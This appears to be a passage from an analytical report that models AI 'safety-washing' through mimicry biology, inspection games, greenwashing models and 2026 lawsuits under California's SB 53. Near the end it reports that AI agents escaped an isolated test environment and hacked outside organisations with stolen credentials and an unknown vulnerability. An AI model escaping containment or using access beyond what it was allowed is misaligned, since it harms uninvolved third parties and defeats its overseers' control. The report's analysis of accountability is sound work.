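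The best evidence that imitators can outnumber originals comes from hoverflies, which are harmless, though many have the yellow and black bands of a wasp or look like a bee. Gilbert complains that none of several hundred studies of hoverfly communities reports the ratio of imitators to originals, so he reconstructs it from trapping records and observers' counts on walks. The table shows some of his ratios, along with the butterfly counts, as shares.

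| Place | Imitators | Imitators per 100 originals | Imitators as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ecuador | One butterfly species | 1 | 1% |
| Sri Lanka and south-western China | Butterflies of 15 species | 4 | 4% |
| Costa Rica | One butterfly species | 61 | 38% |
| Illinois | Close copies of wasps and bumblebees | 100 or fewer | 50% or less |
| French Pyrenees | Wasp-like hoverflies | 200 | 67% |
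| French Pyrenees | Honeybee-like hoverflies | 450 | 82% |
| British woodland | Crude copies of wasps | 400 to 1,900 | 80% to 95% |
| Britain | Honeybee-like hoverflies | Up to 5,000 | Up to 98% |

Azmeh (2000), in *Mimicry and the hoverflies*, also reports that imperfect imitators of social wasps outnumber the wasps "by large factors". Howarth, Edmunds and Gilbert (2004), in *Does the abundance of hoverfly (Syrphidae) mimics depend on the numbers of...*, note that most hoverfly imitators in northern England are rarer than their originals, but four common groups often outnumber theirs.

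The mimics that are so common are mostly crude copies. Close copies of wasps and bumblebees are usually rarer than the insects they resemble. One explanation is that wasps are the most dangerous of these originals, so a bird has good reason to avoid anything that looks even slightly like one. Wasps are also generally less common than bumblebees, which Gilbert ranks as the least noxious. In the ceiling formula, a wasp sting makes *c* large, so hoverflies are a poor guide to any audience that loses little by challenging an honest AI developer.

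Some mimics may also look more convincing to birds than to people. In an experiment Gilbert describes, researchers trained pigeons to tell pictures of wasps from pictures of ordinary flies, then showed them hoverflies. The pigeons mostly ranked the hoverflies as people do, but they judged *Syrphus ribesii* the most wasp-like and also ranked *Episyrphus balteatus* highly. People find neither convincing, and both belong to groups that often outnumber wasps. Similarly, an expert may dismiss a safety framework that most of its readers find reassuring.

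Large numbers of imitators do not by themselves prove that the disguise still works. Howarth and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by counting insects through the day at three woodland sites in 1994. If flying alongside the original helps an imitator, the two should tend to be active in the same hours. After allowing for the month, the habitat, the temperature and the numbers of other insects, the researchers found that in 16 of 17 pairs, imitators were more numerous when their originals were too. The link was statistically significant in nine pairs. It was clearest for the common imitators, which is hard to explain if they get no benefit, although the researchers acknowledge that some pairs might visit the same flowers.

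The mimics' majorities may also be recent. Edmunds reports that wasp-like hoverflies are less common in the ancient forests of Poland and Russia than in secondary forests, fields and gardens. People may therefore have increased the hoverflies' numbers by changing the landscape. If so, the disguise could be losing its effect, and the high British counts would not show a stable balance. The AI industry is changing much faster than the British countryside, so a high share of safety-washers at one moment would be equally hard to interpret.

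Another difficulty is that birds may not control hoverfly numbers. Gilbert says that ecologists would be very surprised if they did, and that the midsummer drop in hoverflies seems to follow the supply of aphids. A hoverfly species can therefore become very common for reasons unrelated to its disguise. Apart from the species that copy bumblebees, no hoverfly species has been clearly shown to have individuals with different patterns. In the swallowtail on the Ryukyu Islands, plain females can become more common when the disguise stops helping, but these hoverflies have no plain form that could replace the disguised one.

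The argument that the washing share settles at the ceiling depends on imitators stopping when they no longer benefit from imitation. A developer can usually stop by withdrawing its framework. But where the law requires a framework, as in California, a large developer cannot lawfully go without one. If it also avoids the expense of practising safety, it remains an imitator even if nobody believes it. The number of empty frameworks would then depend on how many such developers there are and how well the state enforces the law, rather than on how much they benefit from imitation.

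### Empty claims among companies

Researchers and officials have measured how often companies in other industries make claims that they do not live up to. Such a figure is a washing share only if it covers all the companies that made a given promise and compares what each one promised with what it did. Most of the available figures do not meet both conditions.

In a 2020 study, the European Commission assessed 150 environmental claims about products and found that 53.3% gave vague, misleading or unfounded information and 40% had no supporting evidence. In January 2021 it published the results of a screening of company websites, in which national consumer authorities examined 344 environmental claims and had reason to believe that 42% were exaggerated, false or deceptive.

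Neither figure measures the washing share. The 344 claims were selected because they already looked dubious, so the rate among all green claims on those websites was probably lower than 42%. The 2020 study did not select claims in that way, but it judged their wording and supporting evidence rather than what the companies did, so it could fault a vague description of real environmental work and miss a false claim that was worded precisely. Both figures also count claims rather than companies, so one company with many bad claims could weigh heavily. The closest equivalent in AI would be the share of safety frameworks with vague or unsupported passages, which would be a reason for suspicion but would not show how many frameworks are empty.

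In the late 1980s, after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt its codes on health, safety and the environment, but the association did not punish those that ignored them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' practice with that of other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to be members. Members then improved no faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

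An outsider who took membership as a sign of faster improvement would have been wrong on average. This would be expected if most members were imitators, but the study does not report how many were. The average could reflect a few companies that worked hard and many that did nothing. Most members may instead have followed the codes, but the codes may have done little to reduce emissions. A company that kept such a weak promise is not an imitator in the sense used here. The same problem arises with safety frameworks, because a developer can faithfully follow one that requires very little.

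Stock buybacks come closer to showing what proportion of companies are only imitators. A company announces how much of its own stock it plans to buy back. The announcement often raises the stock's price, and investors can later estimate how much the company bought. *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (Stephens and Weisbach, 1998) followed 450 buyback programmes that American companies announced between 1981 and 1990. On average, the companies bought between 74% and 82% of the announced amount within three years. More than half reached their target, while about a tenth bought less than 5% of it.

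Imitators were a minority under either definition of an empty buyback announcement. About 10% were empty if that means the company hardly acted on the announcement. The figure is much higher, though still below one half, if it means the company fell short of its target. But a buyback announcement usually leaves the company free to stop, so falling short does not always break a promise. Investors can also check a buyback from published accounts, whereas outsiders can rarely see how an AI developer reached a decision. Easy checking lowers the ceiling on the share of imitators, so the low rate for buybacks is weak evidence about safety frameworks.

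The choice of definition would matter just as much for AI. A developer might run every test in its framework for nine models and then release a tenth before the results are in. This breaks its promise, but the framework still governs most of what the developer does. Whether that framework counts as empty depends on whether a single breach is enough or the framework must have no effect on decisions. With only a dozen or so frameworks, a few such cases could decide whether imitators appear to be a minority or a majority.

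## The case that developers are not separate species

A developer can start or stop following the safety policies it publishes, whereas a hoverfly cannot become a wasp. The number of developers that practise safety therefore needs explaining too, though the arguments so far took it as given.

On this view, the numbers of honest and dishonest developers depend on how much it costs to practise safety, how much exposure harms a dishonest developer and how readily outsiders challenge safety claims, and honest developers do not limit the number of dishonest ones.

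### Cheats within one species

Automimicry is a closer biological parallel than the hoverfly. In automimicry, all members of a species carry the same warning signal, but some have little or no poison. According to the review *Diversity in warning coloration*, this seems to happen mainly in species that get their poison, or its ingredients, from food. The undefended members make the signal less reliable, so predators attack the defended ones more often, as in Batesian mimicry.

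An insect that takes poison from plants has to move it across the gut, avoid poisoning itself and maintain somewhere to store it, which often uses resources that an insect without poison can put into offspring. In *Parameterising a public good*, Jones, Speed and Mappes (2016) measured the protection that poison provides. They gave each of 50 wild-caught great tits 16 dead mealworms, and varied the share that tasted bitter from none to all. The birds attacked a smaller proportion of the mealworms when more of them were bitter, so the bitter ones protected the edible ones. Of the mealworms they attacked, the birds killed 89% of the edible ones but only 38% of the bitter ones, whatever the mix.

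Poison therefore has a private benefit, surviving an attack, and a shared benefit, fewer attacks on everybody. Undefended animals get the shared benefit without being poisonous. Jones and colleagues put their measurements into a simple model in which an animal must survive 1,000 intervals before it breeds, and in each interval a predator has a one in a thousand chance of noticing it. When being poisonous did not reduce an animal's number of offspring, defended animals took over. When it halved the number, they never became established. When it reduced the number by 15%, the two kinds coexisted. Defended animals did better while they were rare, because attacks were frequent and poison helped them survive. As they became common, attacks fell and this advantage no longer made up for the lost offspring.

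Solving the published equations for other values gives an undefended share of about a quarter if poison reduces an animal's offspring by 10%, roughly half at 15% and about four fifths at 20%. Doubling the length of the season at 15% cuts the undefended share to less than a tenth, because each animal faces more attacks before it breeds. The birds follow the same rule in all these cases, and the ceiling formula would give the same share every time because it contains only the audience's gains and losses.

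A developer also benefits privately from practising safety if a challenge harms it less than it harms an imitator. That condition can fail. Jones and colleagues point out that a bird may swallow a caterpillar whole before its poison takes effect, which makes such poisons hard to explain as protection for the individual. If an investigation damaged a sound developer as badly as it damaged an imitator, no developer would have a selfish reason to practise safety.

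Evidence from natural populations is suggestive. *Evolutionary and ecological processes influencing chemical defense variation* found that levels of cyanide-based poison in the butterfly *Heliconius erato* vary partly for genetic reasons, in a pattern consistent with automimicry. Jones and colleagues also cite a study of large white caterpillars in which undefended individuals were more frequent in larger groups, where each caterpillar has more neighbours to rely on.

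### When an imitator acquires a defence

Even between species, an imitator's status can change. In Florida, the viceroy butterfly looks like the bad-tasting queen butterfly. Prudic, Timmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Mimicry in viceroy butterflies is dependent on abundance of the model*, surveyed eight sites there in 2003 and 2004. They found about 37 queens and 16 viceroys an hour in the south, but 28 viceroys an hour and only about one queen every eight hours in the north. If viceroys depended on queens for protection, they should have been scarce in the north.

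The northern viceroys contained more defensive chemicals than the southern ones. Mantids learned to avoid them after about 4 trials, compared with about 10 for southern viceroys, and avoided them for 15 days rather than 6. The willows that viceroy caterpillars eat had similar chemistry in both regions, so diet does not explain the difference. Prudic and colleagues suggest that northern viceroys evolved stronger defences because they lacked the queens' protection. But this is a correlation across eight sites, and the researchers did not establish whether the difference is inherited. Birds might also respond differently from mantids.

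Look-alikes flourish at the northern sites almost without originals, but this does not contradict the weak version of the conjecture, because a well-defended viceroy is no longer an imitator. Undefended look-alikes were scarce where queens were scarce, apparently because viceroys had become defended rather than because they had died out.

Developers might respond in the same way. If several honest ones withdrew their frameworks, some imitators might begin to practise safety because they could no longer rely on the others' reputation. Conversely, southern viceroys live among many queens and have weak defences, and a developer with trustworthy rivals may likewise get away with doing less.

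### The inspection game

Game theorists use the term "inspection game" for a contest between someone who may break a rule and someone who may check. Suppose that every developer publishes a framework and that practising it costs *a*. A developer with an empty framework saves that cost but loses *L* if an outsider challenges it, which happens with probability *r*. Pretending therefore costs *rL* on average, and developers are indifferent between pretending and practising when

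*r\** = *a*/*L*.

If *a* = 20 and *L* = 100, this is 20%. Developers do better to pretend when outsiders challenge them less often than that, and to practise when challenges are more frequent. The earlier calculation of how often outsiders challenge compared pretending with publishing nothing, whereas this one compares it with practising.

Outsiders still choose whether to challenge, the choice that produced the ceiling, *q\**. With *b* = 10, *c* = 5 and *k* = 1, they gain by challenging only if more than 40% of frameworks are empty. The table gives the results for one developer and one outsider.

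| | Outsider challenges | Outsider does not challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Developer practises | Developer −20, outsider −6 | Developer −20, outsider 0 |
| Developer pretends | Developer −100, outsider +9 | Developer 0, outsider 0 |

As in the Batesian case, no cell is stable, because in each one side would do better to change. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which 40% of frameworks are empty and outsiders challenge 20% of all frameworks. The developers' costs determine how often outsiders challenge, and the outsiders' costs determine what share of frameworks are empty.

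If *L* now doubles to 200, the rate of challenges falls from 20% to 10%, but the washing share stays at 40%. At first, the larger loss persuades some imitators to practise. That takes the washing share below the ceiling, so outsiders challenge less, until pretending is as attractive as it was before. Outsiders now expose 4% of frameworks as empty, down from 8% (40% of the 20% they challenged), so a count of scandals would wrongly suggest that safety-washing had halved.

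Cheaper safety work has the same effect in this game. Halving *a* halves the rate of challenges but does not change the washing share. The washing share falls only if something changes for the outsiders, such as the cost of checking. As in the Batesian case, none of this holds if the loss from exposure is too small, which here means an *L* below 20.

These results depend on outsiders giving up when challenges stop being worthwhile. If a checker instead commits in advance to inspecting a random 25% of frameworks, however few are empty, the result changes. With *L* back at 100, pretending costs 25 on average and practising costs 20, so a developer that weighs only these costs will practise. The washing share drops from 40% to zero. For twelve frameworks, this would take three inspections a year. A larger loss does help here. At *L* = 200, any rate above 10% is enough, so two inspections a year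 would suffice.

The checker has to keep inspecting even when it finds nothing. Each inspection of an honest developer costs it 6, so after several clean years, cutting the inspection budget will look sensible. If developers expect that cut, they have a reason to pretend again. The commitment to inspect has to rest on something the checker cannot easily abandon, such as a statutory duty or a long contract. The inspections also have to detect empty frameworks reliably. If they miss half of them, the checker must inspect more than 40% of all frameworks to have the same effect.

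### A greenwashing game with three strategies

The inspection game leaves out developers that stay silent. The greenwashing model of Ille and Sanchez Carrera includes their equivalent, brown firms that make no environmental claims. Firms in the model can also be green or greenwash, and they move towards whichever strategy earns more.

In one of their examples, a brown firm earns 100. A green firm attracts an extra 80 from customers and investors and spends 60 on cleaner production, so it earns 120. A greenwasher spends 40 on looking green and earns 140 if it escapes detection, but only 90 if the public detects it. Greenwashing saves 20 and detection costs 50, so green firms and greenwashers do equally well when the public detects 20/50, or 40%, of greenwashers, which is again the ratio *a*/*L*.

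In this model, the chance that the public detects a greenwasher equals the share of greenwashers among green-looking firms, minus a deduction that is larger for better disguises. The public does not weigh whether to investigate. If the deduction is 30 percentage points, the market settles at 70% of firms greenwashing and 30% green, with a 40% chance of detection. If the deduction is 70 points, the chance of detection cannot exceed 30% even when every firm greenwashes. A greenwasher then earns at least 125 on average, which is more than a green firm earns, and eventually no green firms remain.

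Green firms survive only if the premium for being green exceeds the cost. If the premium falls from 80 to 50, a green firm earns 90, less than a brown one. The market then ends up all brown or, if the disguise takes off more than 50 points, all greenwashing. Ille and Sanchez Carrera warn that raising the premium in such a market may only encourage greenwashing. A modest reward for looking safe could do the same in AI, if it covered the cost of writing a framework but not of following it.

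The table applies their formula to the market with 70% greenwashers and changes one value at a time.

| Change | Detection rate at which green firms and greenwashers earn the same | Firms that greenwash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% |
| Being green costs 50, not 60 | 20% | 50% |
| The disguise costs 50, not 40 | 25% | 55% |
| The disguise takes off 20 points, not 30 | 40% | 60% |
| The premium is 90, not 80 | 33% | 63% |
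| The penalty is 20, not 10 | 33% | 63% |

A heavier penalty reduces greenwashing in this model, although it left the washing share unchanged in the inspection game. The public in the greenwashing model becomes suspicious according to a fixed rule, as the great tits did in the model of Jones and colleagues, and heavier penalties don't make it less suspicious. The outsiders in the inspection game challenge less often when penalties rise, because they take into account the resources each challenge uses. Ordinary customers of an AI company may behave more like the suspicious public, and a regulator with a tight budget more like the outsiders. The effect of a penalty on AI developers is probably somewhere between the two results.

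Ille and Sanchez Carrera also simulated 2,690 firms on a grid, each comparing itself only with its neighbours. Most firms began brown. In one run, greenwashing spread quickly and public suspicion reached 84%, but clusters of green firms survived and grew to about a third of the market, compared with the 5.5% predicted by the formula. Green firms in a cluster mostly compare themselves with one another, which slows the spread of greenwashing. AI developers that compete for the same customers would be less protected in this way.

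Experience mattered even more. In some simulations, the cost of being green fell by up to half as a firm stayed green, while greenwashers got better at hiding the longer they went undetected. With both effects, every firm eventually became green, as long as the premium was at least as high as the initial cost. Longer punishments did much less. At low premiums they turned greenwashers into brown firms rather than green ones, and at high premiums they hardly changed anything.

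If safety testing also becomes cheaper with practice, early help for developers that do it could matter more than late punishment for those that don't. But the simulated firms look only at past profits, whereas an AI company that expects an inspection next year can prepare for it. The model also leaves out green firms that keep quiet for fear that the public will take them for greenwashers.

### When buyers ignore every label

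Buyers who distrust a signal may stop paying attention to it. Buckley (2023), in *Sector-Scale Proliferation of CSR Quality Label Programs via Mimicry*, considers labels that certify a company's social or environmental conduct. A strict label and a lax one look much the same to a shopper, but the lax one is cheaper to obtain. Buckley treats the unreliable labels as a form of automimicry and predicts that buyers who cannot tell which labels are misleading will ignore them all.

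When buyers ignore every label, an honest company loses its reward but still pays for good conduct, while an imitator loses only what it spent on the pretence. The honest company therefore has more reason to change its behaviour. A challenge, by contrast, hurts the imitator more. Buckley cites research on forestry in central Africa in which companies left a strict label run by a non-governmental organisation for a laxer industry one, a switch that an original in Batesian mimicry cannot make.

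Buckley also looked at fourteen prominent programmes that certify tourism companies, judging them on openness, strict standards, outside audits and recognition by others. None passed every test, and fewer than a quarter counted as high-standard. Buckley sees this as support for the mimicry account, since imitators should be common where buyers are poor at spotting them and lose little when fooled. The ceiling formula implies the same, because a buyer who loses little to a bad label has little to gain from exposing it. But Buckley did not calculate beforehand what share of imitators to expect, so many results would have fitted the account. Also, a programme that publishes too little to be assessed is not necessarily lax.

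If buyers ignored every label, as predicted, companies would have no reason to pay for one, yet tourism alone has more than 160 programmes. Part of the reason may be that labels have other audiences. Buckley mentions supermarkets deciding what to stock and government agencies deciding who may use public resources for profit. Similarly, a safety framework that the public ignores could still be worth publishing if it reassures regulators.

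General distrust need not be permanent. In the signalling game that Casey and colleagues studied, predators and poisonous prey settle on a warning signal, which harmless prey then copy. If the gain from eating harmless prey outweighs the risk, predators can return to a state in which signals mean nothing, and a new signal can then become established. Published frameworks might lose their meaning in the same way, and outside audits might replace them.

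Buckley doubts that the market can manage this unaided, because a lax imitator can undercut any commercial label. Buckley therefore proposes that governments set the standards. In medicine, for example, the law lets only qualified people practise as doctors. In the inspection game, the state would be the checker that commits in advance.

### What a promise shows about an AI company

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to AI companies. It uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers indicate that their products and methods are good for society, from statements of principle to outside audits. Rosenstock argues that a statement of commitment cannot show ethical intent on its own. Nobody can observe intentions, and a developer that only wants approval can publish the same words as one that means them.

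The people who write a company's safety principles may believe every word, but the company's later conduct depends on the pressures it faces. An outsider who knew in January that the principles were sincere would still not know whether the company would follow them in December. Sorting developers into originals and imitators when they publish their principles may therefore be a mistake.

Rosenstock recommends looking for signals that are hard to send without doing what they indicate. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle could not. Bright colours on a poisonous frog are easier to fake, and harmless frogs that copy them make the colours less effective. The paper, which is about AI developers, uses this example of Batesian mimicry to illustrate that some signals are easy to fake, not to work out how many fakes a signal can withstand.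 Fakeable signals can still work if they cost enough to send, as long as honest senders can afford them. In the greenwashing table, greenwashing likewise fell from 70% to 55% when disguise cost more.

Rosenstock's explanation of why deception persists is a problem for every model in which suspicion spreads from one developer to others. A shopper who pays for 5 kg of rice and gets 2 kg will stop trusting that shop, but will still believe that "5 kg" on other shops' bags means 5 kg. If the public treats AI developers like this, an exposed imitator damages only its own reputation, and the feedback that is supposed to limit the number of imitators is weak. Rosenstock adds that too many false labels would eventually make all labels useless, so the feedback may appear only late.

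Vague words allow a slower kind of deception. A seller can gradually shrink a "bushel", then shrink it again once buyers have adjusted. A developer might likewise weaken what it means by a phrase such as "appropriate safeguards", with no clear point at which its framework became empty.

### Which way the causation runs

The inspection game gives the same ratio of imitators to originals as the Batesian derivation because both have the same ceiling, so counting developers at one moment could not show which account is right. The accounts differ on what happens when the number of originals changes.

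Suppose that twenty developers publish safety frameworks and that imitators have reached their ceiling of 40%, so twelve developers practise safety and eight pretend to. Five of the twelve then leave the market. If developers could not switch, as a butterfly cannot, the remaining seven could protect only four or five imitators, and the other imitators would lose their protection. If developers can switch, two of the imitators begin to practise safety, much as northern viceroys seem to have acquired defences, and the market settles at nine that practise and six that pretend.

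If instead nobody leaves but three of the eight imitators reform on principle, the washing share falls to 25% and outsiders challenge less. Three developers that had practised safety only for fear of exposure then start pretending, so there are again twelve that practise and eight that pretend. The reformers have not reduced the number of imitators, because their reform made it safe for others to pretend.

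Some developers may practise safety whatever it costs, perhaps because their founders or staff insist on it. These are the closest equivalent to wasps. If no more than twelve of the twenty are like this, they affect which developers practise but not how many. If fifteen are, the other five can all pretend, because a washing share of 25% is too low to make a challenge worthwhile. The number of imitators then depends on how many developers are willing to pretend, not on the ceiling.

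Where developers do respond to incentives, a change in the payoffs alters both the number that practise safety and the number that pretend to. Suppose twelve of twenty developers practise and eight pretend. If the checking cost rises from 1 to 4, the ceiling rises from 40% to 60%, and four developers switch from practising to pretending. They switch because of the higher checking cost, but an observer might think that the new imitators had driven out honest developers, or that a shortage of honest developers had let the imitators in.

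## Who gains from challenging an empty framework

The washing share depends on what the audience gains and loses by challenging, whether or not developers can switch between practising and pretending. An outsider who exposes an empty safety framework gets no reward as direct as the meal a bird gets from eating a harmless mimic, and one who wrongly accuses a sound developer is not poisoned, as a bird can be when it eats a toxic insect. The gain, *b*, and the loss, *c*, may therefore be very different for AI developers' audiences than for birds.

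### When mistakes hurt

The best direct test of *c* used people instead of birds. Pike and Burman asked 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln to judge small rectangles of blue and yellow pixels. In an original, each pixel had a 50% chance of being blue. In an imitator, the chance ranged from 20% to 80%, so some imitators were nearly perfect and others were obviously too blue or too yellow. Participants studied labelled examples, then saw 30 rectangles one at a time and chose to attack or skip each one. They earned a point for attacking an imitator and lost one for attacking an original. Attacking an original also set off a wristband, which gave some participants a brief electric shock and the others only a vibration.

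Everyone played for the same points, so only *c* differed between the groups. On points alone, the ceiling formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so a participant should attack any rectangle that is more likely than not to be an imitator. If the shock felt as bad as losing another point, a participant should attack only when at least two-thirds sure that the rectangle is an imitator.

Participants who risked a shock skipped cruder imitators than the other group did. The imitators they skipped were on average 5.6 percentage points further from an even mix of colours, and the crudest imitators were about 30 points from an even mix. They also took longer to attack close copies. Similar hesitation by a regulator could help an AI developer with an empty framework, because the developer can release another model while the regulator decides what to do.

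The threat of a shock did not clearly help the originals. Participants skipped them 93% of the time, with no significant difference between the groups, though a study of 30 people could easily miss a modest difference. The experiment supports the idea that crude imitators are protected when mistakes are harmful, but it did not test different proportions of imitators, so it cannot show how common they could become.

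Wrongly distrusting a safe AI developer rarely hurts the way a shock does. A shock is immediate and unmistakable, and it hits the person who made the mistake. A business that avoids a safe developer may get a worse product but never learn that its suspicion was false. Much of the damage falls on the developer, which loses the contract. Most outsiders therefore have less reason for caution than the participants who risked a shock, and this lowers the ceiling. People who depend on the developer, such as its staff, are exceptions.

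### Five audiences

The table suggests what each audience might gain or lose. The entries are inferences, as nobody appears to have measured these payoffs.

| Audience | Gain from challenging an empty framework | Loss from challenging a real one |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Avoids an unreliable supplier | Gives up a good product |
| Investor | Avoids a bad investment | Misses a profit |
| Employee | Stops work they think dangerous | May lose a job, shares and colleagues' trust |
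| Regulator | Wins penalties, court orders and public credit | Wastes staff time and may lose in court |
| Member of the public | Faces a slightly lower risk of a serious accident | Waits longer for a useful product |

Before buying shares, investors benefit from finding out that a framework is empty. Once they own shares, exposing it would reduce the value of their holding, so they may prefer to complain in private or sell quietly. A short seller, who bets that a share price will fall, profits from publishing bad news, but only if the company's shares trade freely.

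Employees often know whether their company follows its framework, so checking takes them almost no effort. But while a bird that bites an imitator always gets its meal, an employee who exposes an empty framework may lose their job because the accusation is true. Such retaliation reduces *b*, the gain from a correct challenge. When *c* = 5 and *k* = 1, lowering *b* from 10 to 2 raises the ceiling from 40% to 6/7, or about 86%.

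Staff are safer when they act together. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that a backlash among OpenAI's staff led its president, Greg Brockman, to withdraw a $25 million donation to a political fund that opposes AI regulation. The dispute was about politics, which employees could read about in the press, not a broken safety promise, but it shows that staff can change a decision at the top of a company.

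### One pays, everyone benefits

The journalist who exposes an empty framework bears the whole burden, while the public gets most of the benefit. Any challenger who gets only part of the benefit faces the same problem. Suppose that exposure is worth 10 in total, with *c* = 5 and *k* = 1 as before. The ceiling is 40% if the challenger gets all of that value, 60% if they get half, and 86% if they get a fifth. A challenger who gets a tenth has no reason to act even if every framework is empty, so when between 40% and 100% of frameworks are empty, a challenge would be worthwhile for the group but not for any one member.

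If all ten beneficiaries also divided the costs equally, the ceiling would return to 40%. Charities and campaign groups can share costs in roughly this way. In November 2026 four American nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's unfair competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they ask for a court order rather than damages, so most of the benefit of winning would go to other people. If some of the five companies practise what they publish and others do not, the suit puts both kinds to the same expense, just as a bird that attacks everything with the warning pattern harms both the defended prey and their mimics.

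Having more potential challengers does not solve the problem, because each can wait for another to act. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that every outsider would gain 4 units if anyone exposed a framework, but whoever exposed it would lose 1. If there are two outsiders and each decides independently, in equilibrium each stays out a quarter of the time, so nobody acts in about 6% of cases. With ten outsiders, each stays out 86% of the time, and nobody acts in 21% of cases. A crowd of journalists, researchers and rival companies could therefore leave a framework unchallenged more often than two people would.

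### People who never relied on the promise

In Batesian mimicry, the bird that trusts an imitator is the one that misses a meal, but an unsafe AI system can harm people who never bought it or read its developer's safety framework.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. The nonprofits' complaint lists other targets of AI agents, including an Australian government health database and the University of New Mexico's digital library. Whether these organisations trusted OpenAI's safety promises did not affect whether an agent attacked them.

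This weakens the earlier, more hopeful example, in which greater danger raised *b* from 10 to 40 and so lowered the ceiling from 60% to 20%. If the extra 30 is harm to strangers, a customer's own *b* is still 10, so the greater danger gives customers no more reason to challenge and their ceiling stays at 60%.

The strangers have a strong reason to challenge an empty framework, but perhaps only after they have been harmed, and some may not know about the harm. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, describes how Anthropic's models got into the systems of three organisations during tests. The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

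Greenwashing has the same feature. Lyon and Maxwell (2011) note in *Greenwash* that when a company makes a private product look better than it is, the buyer suffers most, whereas a falsely green image also affects third parties. They suggest that this is why activists attack greenwashing instead of leaving it to customers.

### What California's law changes

A law can make a developer pay for harm to strangers, and it can pay officials to bring challenges that nobody else would. California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, does some of both. It prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Failing to follow the framework is also a violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on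 severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

The law counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Practising safety could easily cost more than that, and then the fine alone would not stop a developer from pretending, even if somebody always checked. But several violations would cost more, and a lost case could also drive away customers and staff.

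SB 53 also makes reporting less risky for some employees. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a company cannot retaliate against "covered employees" who report violations or substantial dangers to public safety. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learns of a broken promise would have to rely on other laws for protection.

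In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public allegation of a violation. OpenAI had classed its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk, and its framework required special safeguards to stop such models from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework and that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, but it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

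The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since. If vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, challengers can expect to gain less and must do more work to check a framework. Both effects raise the ceiling on how many developers can imitate safety without practising it.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described SB 53 as setting a low bar, which is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A developer with an empty framework can therefore obey the law either by doing more of what it promises or by promising less. If it promises less and keeps its word, it is no longer an imitator, and the washing share falls even though its AI systems are no safer.

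The year's best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack, also fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI made it public voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) notes that the law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so these gaps matter beyond California.

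### The states' suits and the federal inquiry

The larger legal challenges of 2026 rely mainly on older laws against deceiving consumers or endangering the public. On 14 October eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits against OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states also say OpenAI misled consumers about the chatbot's safety. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them.

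These are allegations about a product that people use every day. A state could win without proving that OpenAI's safety framework for severe risks is empty, even if OpenAI followed it exactly. The suits are still useful evidence of what a regulator can gain. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want civil penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT, and some also want limits on self-improving AI models. Earlier, in August, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state about children's safety on its platforms. That is 18,000 times the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation, although the settlement covered many claims.

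The states probably saved money as well. Hashim and Irwin report that the states used a template from New Mexico's case against Meta. Once one state has worked out how to bring a case, the next can bring one for less, so one successful challenge can lower the ceiling for other regulators.

California's own suit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed on 16 November, comes closer to an accusation of safety-washing. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

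The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law. Nuisance law can cover harm to people who never relied on a safety promise, whereas deception law is about misleading people. Bonta argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from unsafe experiments.

Even a state with subpoena powers can find it hard to check a developer. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted communications. If that is true, a developer can raise *k* by making checking harder for its own regulator.

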